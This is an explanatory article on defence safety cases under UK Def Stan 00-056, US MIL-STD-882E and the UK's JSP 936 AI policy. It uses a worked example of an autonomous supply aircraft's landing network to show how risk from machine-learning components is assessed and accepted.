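# Defence safety cases and machine learning components

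## What a safety case is and how defence buyers use one

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's Ministry of Defence asks its suppliers for one when it buys ships, aircraft, vehicles or software that could hurt somebody. The US Department of Defense reaches a similar decision by following a set sequence of steps for finding hazards and reducing their risk. Both practices developed around machines whose designers could write down what each part should do and then check that it did. Some newer military systems contain parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification, and it is much less clear how to argue convincingly that these parts are safe.

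### Hazards, accidents and arguments

The British vocabulary comes from Defence Standard 00-056 (Def Stan 00-056), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), now at Issue 8. A hazard is a situation or event that could cause harm, such as a winch drum turning a few inches from somebody's hand. An accident is an event, or chain of events, that unintentionally kills or injures someone. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The ministry defines "safe" as free from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", not free of all risk. This leaves open how much is tolerable, which British practice settles with a test called ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

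The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A good case for an aircraft that patrols open sea therefore gives a buyer very little information about the safety of the same aircraft over a town. Under the ministry's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), it is not enough to show that a system could be safe, or would be safe in some unrealistic situation. A supplier's case comes with caveats and assumptions, and somebody has to ensure that these hold where the system operates.

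An argument of this kind has only a few working parts. Here is an invented one for a deck winch, cut down to five lines:

- Claim: the winch is acceptably safe for hauling stores aboard.
- Context: a trained crew uses it on a lit deck, with loads of up to two tonnes.
- Reasoning: hazard analysis found two ways the winch could injure someone, a trapped hand and a snapped cable, so the claim holds if the design controls both.
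- Evidence: in 200 trials the guard stopped the drum before a dummy hand reached it.
- Evidence: sample cables held five times the maximum load.

The reasoning line is easy to skip. If there is another way to get hurt, say because the motor can restart while someone is cleaning the drum, the claim is false even though both test results are true. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York treat this reasoning as a core part of the method. An argument has to connect the evidence to the claim and explain why the evidence counts. Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim (the "goal") is at the top of the page, lines run down from it through the reasoning to smaller claims, and the evidence is at the bottom, with the context attached at the side. A diagram is hardly worth the trouble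 for a five-line argument, but for a warship, with analyses of the whole ship and of its components, it lets a reviewer find any claim that has no support.

The UK Ministry of Defence also sets conditions on the evidence. It should be objective where practicable, and it must be diverse, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. The contractor must justify the methods it used to gather the evidence. The engineering work must also be able to uncover counter-evidence, which is evidence that could refute a safety claim. If the winch guard jammed in one of the 200 trials, a reader should be able to find that trial starting from the contractor's summary.

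### From nuclear licensing to defence contracts

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other dangerous industries, including defence, later adopted them along with goal-setting regulation, in which an authority states the outcome it wants and the supplier argues that it has achieved that outcome, using any methods it can defend. Prescriptive regulation instead lists the methods that the supplier must show it followed.

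Def Stan 00-056 is a goal-setting standard. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence prescribes no methods, tools or techniques, and contractors must justify their choices in the safety case. The ministry encourages them to use civil standards where they fit, such as those for airborne software or road vehicles. The standard is still binding. Issue 8 changed "should" to "shall" in earlier requirements to avoid what the revision notes call "commercial ambiguity", and a contractor must get the ministry's agreement before departing from a clause.

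Because the standard does not prescribe methods, a buyer has to judge the supplier's safety argument, which takes more time and knowledge of the system than checking whether the supplier ran a listed test. It also means the standard can cover machine learning without being rewritten. The ministry has so far added a few short notes, in which it concedes that a contractor may be unable to trace requirements into a trained model and asks for an alternative argument in that case.

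Def Stan 00-056 has several neighbours. "JSP" stands for Joint Service Publication, the series in which the ministry issues its internal policy.

| Document | Subject | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Def Stan 00-056 | Safety of whole systems, products and services | Contractors |
| Def Stan 00-055 | Safety of software, its data and programmable hardware | Contractors |
| JSP 815 | The overall safety management system for defence | Ministry and armed forces |
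| JSP 376 | Safety through buying, use and disposal | Ministry and armed forces |
| JSP 936 | Dependable artificial intelligence | Ministry and armed forces |
| Military Aviation Authority rules | Safety of military flying and aircraft | Everyone in military aviation |

For aviation, the UK Ministry of Defence keeps a single document, the Air System Safety Case. The contractor's contribution to it is called a safety assessment, rather than a safety case as it would be elsewhere.

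### What the ministry does with it

The UK Ministry of Defence calls the safety case "the foundation stone for managing safety risks" in its acquisition policy. Work on it starts before anyone has chosen a design, in the first of seven phases that run from early ideas to disposal. At first it may contain little more than a list of likely hazards and the requirements that follow from them. Later it must show that the design meets those requirements, and later still that the system's operators are following them.

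Safety cases inform spending decisions from early in a programme. Each of the first three phases ends with a formal decision on whether to continue. At key decision points, the official who runs the programme signs a safety case report, which summarises the argument at that date. Safety advisers at the ministry's head office read the supporting evidence. They tell the committee that approves the spending whether the programme manages safety as the policy requires, but give no opinion on whether the system is safe. A named official, called the accountable person, makes that judgement and has the power to decide that the remaining risk to life is acceptable.

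When the UK Ministry of Defence controls the trials of a system, those trials need a separate safety case, because people will be standing near a machine whose behaviour nobody yet fully understands. When the system enters service, ownership of the main case passes to the command that will use the system. An officer in the field is unlikely to read the full case, so contractors may also have to write a command summary, a short account of the assumptions and limits within which the system is safe to use. The ministry does not automatically receive the full case. It warns that if it wants another firm to look after the system later, the contract has to provide for the case to be transferred.

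### The American process and the missing argument

The American counterpart is MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The current version is an amended edition, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The series dates from July 1969. According to slides in the archive of NDIA, the US defence industry's association, a working group had counted 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, and the Air Force was to prepare a new edition, 882F, if the reviewers backed one.

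The US Department of Defense uses the term "mishap" where the British use "accident", and a mishap includes damage to equipment, property or the environment. An uncrewed aircraft crashing in an empty field is therefore a mishap under the American definition, but it is not an accident under the British one, which requires someone to be killed or injured.

The process has eight elements. The programme manager and the contractor document their approach, identify the hazards, grade each one by severity and probability, choose measures to reduce the risk, put them in place, check that they work, get an authorised official to accept the remaining risk, and monitor risk for the rest of the system's life. A contract may add optional tasks listed at the back of the standard. The contractor must produce one of these, the Safety Assessment Report (Task 301), only if the contract names it. The report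 gives the scheme used for grading risks, the results of tests and analyses, the status of every hazard, and the precautions that remain necessary. It ends with a statement on whether the system is ready for testing, for operation or for the next phase of the purchase.

For the winch, such a report would list the hazards of a trapped hand and a snapped cable, each with its grade and test results. The contractor must have searched for hazards systematically, but need not explain in a single argument why the search was good enough and why the results together show that the winch is safe on that deck.

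British buyers meet this difference in practice, since they buy equipment that suppliers have developed to the American standard. Annex O in Part 2 of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the guidance volume of Def Stan 00-056, tells contractors how to make up the gap. It describes 882E as a process-based standard that should yield much of the evidence but no safety case. The contractor must therefore carry out Task 301 and add a structured argument to the report. The annex then works through what else is missing:

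- The American risk grades do not answer the British question. The contractor has to rework them in terms of risk to life, so that an official can decide whether each risk is ALARP and tolerable.
- The UK Ministry of Defence finds no requirements for system design integrity in 882E, so the contractor must propose a scheme of its own. Design integrity is the extent to which a design is free of flaws that could lead to a hazard.
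- Cyber security and the integrity of data need separate treatment.
- Somebody must write the command summary.
- The arrangements for oversight have to be British ones. They must identify the posts whose holders can accept a risk, and they must give reasonable access to the independent safety auditor, an assessor from outside the project who checks the safety work for the ministry, if there is one.

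Apart from this long list of exceptions, the ministry accepts 882E work as covering how a contractor defines safety requirements, achieves them, and continues to meet them in service. The two regimes are similar enough that a good American hazard file provides most of the raw material for a British safety case. The British contractor must still write the argument that connects this material, and if nobody can interpret how a component works, that argument is harder to supply than the test results.

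### Learned components, and a landing to argue about

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Today it is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing thousands, millions or more adjustable numbers. To build a network that finds people in photographs, engineers collect many images, mark which ones contain a person, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network's answers match the marks as often as possible. The engineers never write a rule for what a person looks like, and they can't simply read one off the numbers afterwards.

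The UK Ministry of Defence's Def Stan 00-056 classes anything implemented in software or programmable hardware as a "programmable element", so a trained neural network falls into the same category as hand-written code. The ministry accepts that some systems, such as autonomous ones, may behave unexpectedly because of how they are designed. When that happens, the contractor must determine whether the unexpected behaviour was a harmless part of the design or counter-evidence to the safety claim.

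Suppose the armed forces buy an uncrewed aircraft that delivers supplies and lands by itself in a clearing. Before it descends, a camera photographs the ground and a neural network classifies the picture as "clear" or "occupied". The aircraft lands if the answer is "clear", and climbs away to try again later if it is "occupied". It makes 500 landings a year for 10 years, and a person is in the landing area at 1 landing in 1,000. Over those 5,000 landings, the network should encounter a person, which is what it is there to detect, about five times.

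The hazard is a descent onto an occupied landing area, and the accident is the aircraft striking whoever is there. The network can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm wastes fuel and delays the supplies. A miss creates the hazard. If *m* is the chance that the network misses a person who is there, the chance of the hazard at any one landing is

*m* × 1/1,000

and the number of such descents to expect over 5,000 landings is 5 × *m*. Overall accuracy says almost nothing about *m*. A network that answered "clear" every single time would be right at 99.9 per cent of landings, and it would bring the aircraft down on all five people.

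The winch's five lines can be rewritten for this aircraft, and the first two are fairly easy. The claim is that the aircraft is acceptably safe to land by itself, and the context is a certain kind of clearing in stated light and weather. The reasoning would be that the aircraft can strike someone only if a person is there and the network misses them, so the claim holds if misses are rare enough. (This example ignores the possibility that someone walks into the clearing after the check, but a real case would have to address it.) The evidence lines then need a believable figure for *m* with this camera, over this sort of ground, for people who may be lying down, half under a tree or dressed in camouflage.

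## How much risk counts as acceptable

Suppose trials put *m*, the chance that the landing network misses a person who is there, at 1 in 100. The aircraft should encounter about five people in 5,000 landings, so on average it will descend onto 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 of them. If every such descent kills, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 over the aircraft's ten years, or one for every 20 aircraft. British practice, the American risk matrix and the UK's newer policy on military AI offer different ways of deciding whether that is low enough, and the same aircraft can do well on one and badly on another.

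### Which deaths count

All of these tests concern accidents. An accident in Britain, or a mishap in America, must involve unintended harm, except that the US Department of Defense also counts environmental harm from planned events. A missile's safety case therefore covers a warhead exploding in storage but not the destruction of the target. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, likewise separates harmful effects from intended military effects. It adds that even when forces intend harm, they should show that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage. Whether an attack is lawful is a separate matter, on which projects must take legal advice.

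A neural network that identifies targets makes this distinction less clear. If it labels a farmer's van as a missile launcher and the crew fires, the weapon works as designed but kills someone nobody meant to kill. On a plain reading of both definitions, that death is accidental, but the law of armed conflict also applies to it.

The supply aircraft is an easier case, since anyone it lands on is the victim of an accident. Its false alarms are harder to classify, because Def Stan 00-056 covers a system's effectiveness and reliability only where they create a risk to life. It doesn't cover an aborted landing that delays rations, but it may cover one that delays blood for a wounded soldier. Engineers can usually lower *m* by having the network report "occupied" on weaker evidence, but this causes more aborted landings, so they need to know which deliveries are urgent before they choose the setting.

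### The British bands

British practice sorts risks to life into three bands. The Ministry of Defence takes them from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, which set out its reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The top band is unacceptable (or intolerable) risk, where an activity has to change or stop whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. The bottom band is broadly acceptable risk, which people regard as trivial and which the regulator would not usually ask anyone to reduce further. The middle band is tolerable risk, which people put up with for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it from time to time.

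HSE attaches figures to the boundaries, all of them for one individual's chance of death in a year:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The stricter upper limit is for people outside the workforce who bear a risk so that society as a whole can benefit. HSE calls the figures guidelines and accepts that what people tolerate may differ between peace and war. It also says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000.

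To compare the landing figure with this table, the expected 0.05 deaths in ten years must be converted to 0.005 a year. If one loader works at every landing and is the only person ever in the clearing, that loader's risk is 1 in 200 a year, five times the limit for workers. If the risk is spread evenly over 50 soldiers, each has a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is tolerable if it is ALARP. If the 50 are villagers, the same risk is at the limit for the public. Spreading it over 5,000 people lowers each person's risk to 1 in a million a year, which borders on broadly acceptable, but the expected number of deaths stays the same.

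Limits on individual risk don't account for this, and HSE does not rely on them alone. It also weighs what it calls societal concerns, such as many deaths at once or harm to vulnerable groups, and says these often matter more than the individual figures. For a single major industrial site, it proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

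### The price of a second sensor

In the tolerable band, the contractor must follow good practice and then keep looking for further measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. This test comes from case law. In Edwards v National Coal Board, which HSE treats as the key case, the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. It held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

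A sum shows what this means for the aircraft. Suppose a heat-sensing camera would detect nine in ten of the people whom the network misses. Expected deaths over the aircraft's life fall from 0.05 to 0.005, so the camera averts 0.045. In HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, the regulator puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself and the rest is financial, such as lost output and legal costs. The benefit of the camera is then

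0.045 × £2,264,000 ≈ £102,000

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the contractor would pay no more than £102,000 for the camera, including purchase, fitting and ten years of upkeep. ALARP can require the contractor to pay more. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, divides the cost of a measure by its benefit and assumes that anyone in the tolerable band should accept a ratio of at least 1. The acceptable ratio rises with the risk. The guidance mentions a suggested upper value of 10 but acknowledges that it is unclear how the ratio rises in between. With a ratio of 10, the contractor would have to fit the camera at any price up to about £1 million. The contractor clearly has to fit it at £60,000 and can reasonably decline at £2 million. At £300,000 the ratio is about 3, and the answer depends on how close the risk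 to people on the ground is to the upper limit of the tolerable band. The lone loader's risk of 1 in 200 a year is in the unacceptable band, so it has to come down whatever the cost.

Two of the inputs are questionable. The first is the value assigned to a death, and HSE recommends checking how much the result changes when that value changes. The second is the "nine in ten", which is harder to assess because it measures the camera's success with people the network has already missed, and somebody lying under a tree may be difficult for both sensors to detect. If the camera detects nine in ten people in general but only half of those the network misses, the benefit falls to about £57,000.

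### The American matrix

Under MIL-STD-882E, a US Department of Defense standard, the programme grades each hazard for severity and probability, then looks up the risk level in a grid. The standard has four severity categories. "Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers an injury that causes someone to miss a day or more of work, or a loss of at least $100,000. "Negligible" covers anything less severe.

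The probability bounds in this version of the grid come from an appendix to the standard:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (0.1 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (0.01 to 0.1) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.001 to 0.01) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.000001 to 0.001) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
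| Improbable (below 0.000001) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. The department does not allow a hazard to be given that level because of warnings, training or protective equipment, so a sign telling people to stay out of the clearing would not be enough. The risk level also determines how senior an official must accept the risk.

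With 0.05 expected deaths over its life, the aircraft is in the "probable" row and the "catastrophic" column, so the risk is High. But the numerical bounds are guidance, and the mandatory part of the standard describes "probable" in words, as something that will occur several times in the life of an item. A death on one aircraft in 20 doesn't fit that description and is closer to "remote", which the standard describes as unlikely but possible. A remote catastrophe is only Serious. The department generally prefers representative data to verbal grading, which favours High, but a programme that graded by the words alone could defend the lower level.

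The unit of exposure affects the grade even more. The appendix lets a programme count mishaps per lifetime, per flight hour, per missile firing or per year of service. The expected deaths per landing are 0.05 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is "remote" and therefore Serious. Over a fleet of 20 aircraft, the expected deaths come to 1, which is "frequent" and therefore High. The programme must document its numerical definitions, so a reader can at least find out which unit it used.

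The grid is also coarse. The heat-sensing camera cuts expected deaths tenfold, to 0.005, but the risk stays High. To reach Serious, the network and camera together would have to miss fewer than 1 person in 5,000. The risk would then stay Serious until they missed fewer than 1 in 5 million, because the "remote" row spans a factor of a thousand. A manager who looked only at the risk levels would see no reason to buy the camera, although the British calculation supports buying it. The department tells programmes to reduce any hazard they can't eliminate to the lowest acceptable level, but only within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance, which is a weaker requirement than gross disproportion. The grid also doesn't distinguish one death from a thousand, which matters for frontier AI.

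### Comparison with what the machine replaces

Where AI supplements or replaces an existing approach, JSP 936 tells projects to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable (paragraph 76). If they are, it may be appropriate to show that performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or GALE (paragraph 77). In some cases, a project can also defend its AI by showing that it poses no more specific risk than whatever did the job before (paragraph 208). The Ministry of Defence gives the example of planning a vehicle's route, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned it.

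For the landing aircraft, the existing approach might be a remote pilot watching the camera feed. Suppose there is a record of 1,000 occasions when somebody was in the landing area. The pilot misses 20 people, all in deep shade. The network misses 10, which is the 1 in 100 assumed so far. Two of the 10 are in shade, and the other eight are in the open at noon, wearing orange rain capes that hardly appeared in the training pictures. Only 10 people in the record wore such a cape, and the pilot saw all of them.

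Keeping the pilot would mean ten more deaths in total than using the network, and a commander who did so to protect the cape-wearers would owe the people in the shade an explanation. This is the best argument for a global comparison. The ministry's route-planning example also supports one, since it concerns the overall risk of failure.

One good reason to hesitate, though, is that the cape-wearers' chance of being missed has gone from about nothing to 8 in 10. HSE sets individual limits so that nobody can use a good total to justify that kind of exposure. Ground crews also know roughly what pilots overlook and can keep out of the shade, but nobody would think to avoid orange. The total also holds only for the mix of people in the record. If the army issues capes to more of its loaders, so that 100 people in 1,000 wear one, the network misses about 80 of them and becomes four times as dangerous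 as the pilot. An enemy who learned of the weakness could change the mix on purpose.

GALE can support the decision to replace the pilot, but it does not justify leaving the problem with the capes unfixed. Averting those eight deaths is worth about £18 million at HSE's value for preventing a fatality, and new training pictures or a different colour of cape would cost far less. ALARP therefore requires the repair once someone has noticed the problem, even though the network is safer overall than the pilot.

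### When nobody knows the failure rate

All three methods above depend on *m*. The British bands also require the number of people who share the risk, and the matrix also requires a unit of exposure. For the comparison, if the pilot and the network judge the same pictures, the project can rank them without knowing how often people wander into clearings. But it also needs the pilot's miss rate, measured under realistic conditions, and a set of pictures that resembles the places where the aircraft will land.

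Suppose the engineers can say only that *m* is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20. Expected deaths then lie between 0.0005 and 0.25. The matrix gives anything from Serious to High, and the heat-sensing camera is worth between £1,000 and £509,000. Testing narrows the range, but the number of trials needed rises steeply as *m* gets smaller.

Both defence ministries let a programme proceed without a numerical probability. The US Department of Defense calls verbal probability descriptions "necessary and appropriate" where there are no data. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts justified qualitative estimates of a reasonable worst case, if it has agreed to them. An engineer who has no idea how the network will behave over snow can therefore write "remote", and the matrix will give a grade of "Serious" that looks the same as one based on thousands of trials. The main objection to the matrix is that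 it makes ignorance look like measurement. HSE has a similar concern about numerical risk estimates in general, and warns that relying on them alone can mislead and lead to decisions that are not safe enough.

Defenders of the method can answer that an engineer can state the uncertainty beside the estimate. British contractors must record the assumptions, data and judgements behind each estimate so that others can reconstruct it. Under JSP 936, performance targets should come with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, and the owners of a risk are responsible for understanding the uncertainty and telling everyone involved in operating the system. The entry for the aircraft might then read "Serious to High, from daylight trials over grass, none over snow", which is much more useful than either rating alone.

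This answer works for what HSE calls uncertainty, where people know which factors matter but not how large their effect is. It works less well for what HSE calls ignorance, where people are unaware of a factor altogether. The entry can include snow because somebody thought of it, but nobody had thought of the orange rain capes, and no range of values for *m* drawn from pictures without capes would have allowed for them. HSE's remedies are to consult people from many disciplines and to show outsiders the reasoning early, which makes it more likely that someone will identify a missing factor.

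Another way to manage without the missing number is to count safeguards. For software, an appendix to MIL-STD-882E suggests grading a defect by how many independent safeguards remain to prevent it from causing a death. The risk is High with none, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. The aircraft's risk is High with only its network and Serious with the heat-sensing camera added, an improvement that the probability grid did not show. This method does not require an estimate of *m*, but someone must show that the safeguards are independent, because two sensors that both fail to detect a person under a tree count as only one.

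Where even that is impossible, HSE advises assuming a credible bad case, which can range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, depending on how much is uncertain. For the aircraft, the worst possible case is a network that misses everybody, which means five expected deaths, and hardly anyone would approve that. JSP 936 lists reasons why AI is harder to assure than ordinary software, including imprecise requirements and unpredictable behaviour, and states that the forces must not adopt AI where these present too much risk.

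## Who accepts the risk that remains

In Britain, the accountable person decides whether an AI system poses too much risk to life, and a newer chain of officials reviews the ethics of using AI. In the United States, a risk's grade on the risk matrix determines how senior the official who accepts it must be, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. In both countries, these officials rely on evidence from a supplier, who may be unable or unwilling to share much of the information behind a trained model.

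### From the contractor to the accountable person

Suppose trials of the supply aircraft have just shown that the network misses 8 of the 10 people who wear orange rain capes. Under Def Stan 00-056, the contractor enters the hazard in a hazard log, a running record of every known hazard and the action taken on it, and estimates the risk to life. It then looks for remedies in a set order of preference: eliminating the hazard, substitution, engineering controls, rules and training, protective clothing, and monitoring. Retraining the network on pictures of capes is an engineering control, so it ranks above an order telling loaders not to wear them, even though the army could issue that order tomorrow.

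The contractor takes this analysis to a safety committee made up of the contractor, the UK Ministry of Defence and anyone else with a stake in the system. The ministry justifies the committee on the grounds that the contractor understands the engineering, while the ministry understands how the forces will use the aircraft, what else will operate near it and how much risk is acceptable. The committee reviews and endorses the safety work and decides which remedies take priority. If the contract includes support in service, the committee must approve changes before the contractor makes them.

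Only an accountable person, not the committee, can declare the risk ALARP and tolerable, and a system normally has more than one such person during its life. An official on the buying side makes the judgement for the acquisition project, using the contractor's safety case. An official in the command that flies the aircraft then makes it again for that command's operations, and may need a separate safety case wherever the command's plans differ from what the buyer assumed. In military aviation this second official is usually an aviation duty holder, a post that dates from the reforms after the loss of the RAF's Nimrod XV230. A duty holder is personally and legally accountable for keeping the risk ALARP and tolerable.

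The ministry reserves the judgement for its own people partly because it is the employer, and a contract does not remove its duty of care to its staff and the public. The judgement also needs facts that a contractor often lacks. Some contractors analyse only the design's contribution to the risk and never learn how often crews will fly, over whom, or what happens to a platoon whose supplies fail to arrive. In war, an ALARP judgement also includes the military disadvantages of a safety measure. The ministry can decline a safety change because it needs the equipment in action, provided somebody restores safety as soon as possible. A company should not make that decision on behalf of soldiers, especially when it wants to sell the aircraft.

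Defence contractors are still responsible, because everyone who controls an activity has a duty to reduce its risks. They also cannot claim Crown immunity from prosecution.

A learned component makes this arrangement harder to apply, because the accountable person answers for a judgement that rests almost entirely on other people's work. An officer can inspect a winch guard directly, but has to judge the landing network from trial results and the contractor's account of which pictures went into training. Where evidence is missing, the contractor must explain why it is still reasonable to operate the system and how to reduce the remaining risk. If it cannot, it must tell the ministry, so that the accountable person and the committee can help to resolve the problem. In the capes example, the duty holder might allow flights on condition that loaders leave their capes behind, and lift the condition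 once a retrained network has passed its trials.

### Auditors, regulators and the commander

The contractor appoints a safety auditor from outside the teams under audit to check that staff are following the safety management plan. The ministry may also appoint an independent safety auditor, who can also assess whether the plan itself is good. The independent auditor is entitled to reasonable access to the data behind the safety case. If export controls or similar restrictions limit this access, the contractor must warn the ministry early, and the parties often resolve the problem with a non-disclosure agreement.

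The independent safety auditor has no veto under the standard. Contractors must correct faults found in an audit only once the parties agree that they are faults, and the remedy is settled through the safety committee. An auditor who considered ten cape-wearers far too few for a trial could say so in writing. The accountable person could still approve the flights, but that decision would be hard to defend after an accident because the auditor's objection would be on file.

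A regulator checks that everyone follows the law and the rules, but the accountable person makes the decision on risk to life. In defence the regulator is often the Defence Safety Authority, a part of the ministry with an independent role under its own charter. Contractors must give regulators the information they need. When a contractor runs a service for the forces, such as a series of trial flights, regulators may be among those who review the safety documents before it begins.

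The officer who sends the aircraft out reads the command summary, which also covers what else to consider before a particular mission. The UK Ministry of Defence lets the contractor write several, for different kinds of mission. An invented one for the supply aircraft might contain these lines:

- Land in daylight, on grass, in clearings at least 40 metres across.
- Expect the network to miss about 1 in 100 of the people who are in the clearing.
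- Nobody in or near the clearing may wear an orange rain cape.
- Nobody has tested the network over snow.

The ministry expects these summaries to matter more for systems that work in uncertain surroundings, where one machine may pass another a probability instead of a firm answer. A good summary like this one can show an officer considering a landing in fresh snow for a wounded soldier that the landing would go beyond the evidence, but not how dangerous it would be.

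### The ethics layer

JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, leaves existing software and safety roles in place but adds more officials. The ministry argues that AI needs extra governance because of public concern about it, especially in weapons and in systems that directly affect people, such as personnel software. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who ensures that all its AI projects have suitable ethical checks. The organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

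Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the impact could be with how likely it is. The rating decides who approves the project:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which can delegate further |

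(The ministry's table gives severe risks no route of their own, and its layout suggests that they follow critical ones.)

The rating measures residual risk, meaning the risk that would remain if every control were in place and working as intended. This is sensible, because otherwise nearly every weapon project would go to a minister, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever judges the controls. Without controls, an aircraft that might come down on villagers could easily rate as severe. If the project team is confident in the network and the cape rule, it can rate the aircraft as moderate, and the organisation can approve it internally. The most senior officials then see the project only if the people running it doubt their own controls.

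The ministry limits this to some extent. It gives special attention to AI in weapons and to novel or contentious uses, and its central AI policy unit must be told about any project whose ethical risk is serious enough to be owned at the top of the department. A project must also repeat its risk assessment when its scope or outputs change enough to alter the overall risk. These rules help most when a project is obviously sensitive. A logistics aircraft with an optimistic risk assessment could still attract little notice.

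The RAISO's position is slightly unclear. When AI moves from development into use, JSP 936 requires the receiving organisation's RAISO to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". But the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the first year's assurance statements, describes the role as strategic and says that RAISOs are not responsible for assuring or deploying individual systems. The two are consistent if "accept" means agreeing that the organisation has the right people and procedures. Either way, Def Stan 00-056 still leaves the judgement on risk to life to the accountable person.

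### When safety and ethics disagree

The two reviews should usually give the same result, since an aircraft that kills people by mistake fails both. Their results can still differ because the reviews measure different things.

Suppose the network misses villagers in local dress more often than soldiers in uniform, because the training pictures came from army exercises. Each villager's risk of death is 1 in 50,000 a year, a fifth of HSE's limit for the public, and the duty holder judges it tolerable and ALARP because better pictures would take a year to collect in a war zone. An ethics reviewer could object that most of the aircraft's errors affect the people who gain least from it. JSP 936 requires projects to look for unwanted bias that could cause harm and to plan how to monitor and reduce it, so the objection would have some force even though each person's risk is within HSE's limit.

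The safety and ethics reviewers could also disagree about human control. The ministry's policy is based on meaningful human control, exercised through whatever human involvement suits the context. An ethics reviewer might therefore want a remote pilot to confirm each landing. This would work well in the record of 1,000 occasions used earlier. The pilot saw everyone wearing a cape and the network missed only two people in the shade, so if both had to agree that the ground was clear, they would miss at most two people. But if an enemy jammed the radio link while the aircraft was carrying blood, the pilot could not confirm the landing. The safety reviewer might accept the network landing alone, but the ethics reviewer might object. JSP 936 does not require a human decision at every step, so whether the landing is acceptable depends on whether limits set in advance give people enough control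 over it.

The policy has no general rule for resolving such a disagreement. In principle, either side can stop the aircraft. The duty holder's approval covers only risk to life, and an organisation must halt development or use where ethical risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. Likewise, ethical approval can't make an intolerable risk to life tolerable. In practice, a duty holder may find it hard to refuse a project if a minister several levels above has approved its ethics, although the safety standard gives the duty holder the right to refuse.

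For large or ethically risky projects, the Ministry of Defence recommends an ethics manager and a means of independent ethical assurance. It suggests that the safety or quality manager may be well suited to the ethics post, if they are competent and independent enough. Combining the posts avoids duplicate paperwork, and someone who already knows the hazard log is well placed to spot who bears the risk. But it also makes a disagreement between the two roles less likely to reach anyone else.

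### How the British system has worked so far

*Laying the Groundwork* is the fullest official account of how these arrangements work in practice. By October 2025, 17 organisations had a RAISO, from the Army and the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The Ministry of Defence calls the work "formative" and reports that the main difficulty given in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage affects the whole chain, because a senior officer without expert staff has little choice but to believe the project team.

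The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. This is hard to check because the summary gives no figures for projects at each ethical rating, referrals to ministers or systems stopped, and it is based on organisations' accounts of themselves. According to the summary, officials also manage risks at the lowest appropriate level, to balance speed against safeguards. Together with the residual ratings, this means that most approvals will happen out of public view.

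In 2021 the Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel to advise on its general approach, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. The ministry said the panel would meet several times a year and had no power to make decisions. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record a meeting in December 2025, the first since February. The ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser, standing in as chair, stressed the value of outside challenge.

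Drone Wars, a campaign group, reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. It also describes a new Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Development), which has £100 million to speed up military use of AI and ministerial exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. That description leaves unclear whether those controls include any safety or ethical approval. The panel was advisory, so replacing it removes no required sign-off. But it reviewed draft policies and real cases, and how much the change matters depends on whether the new group includes critics.

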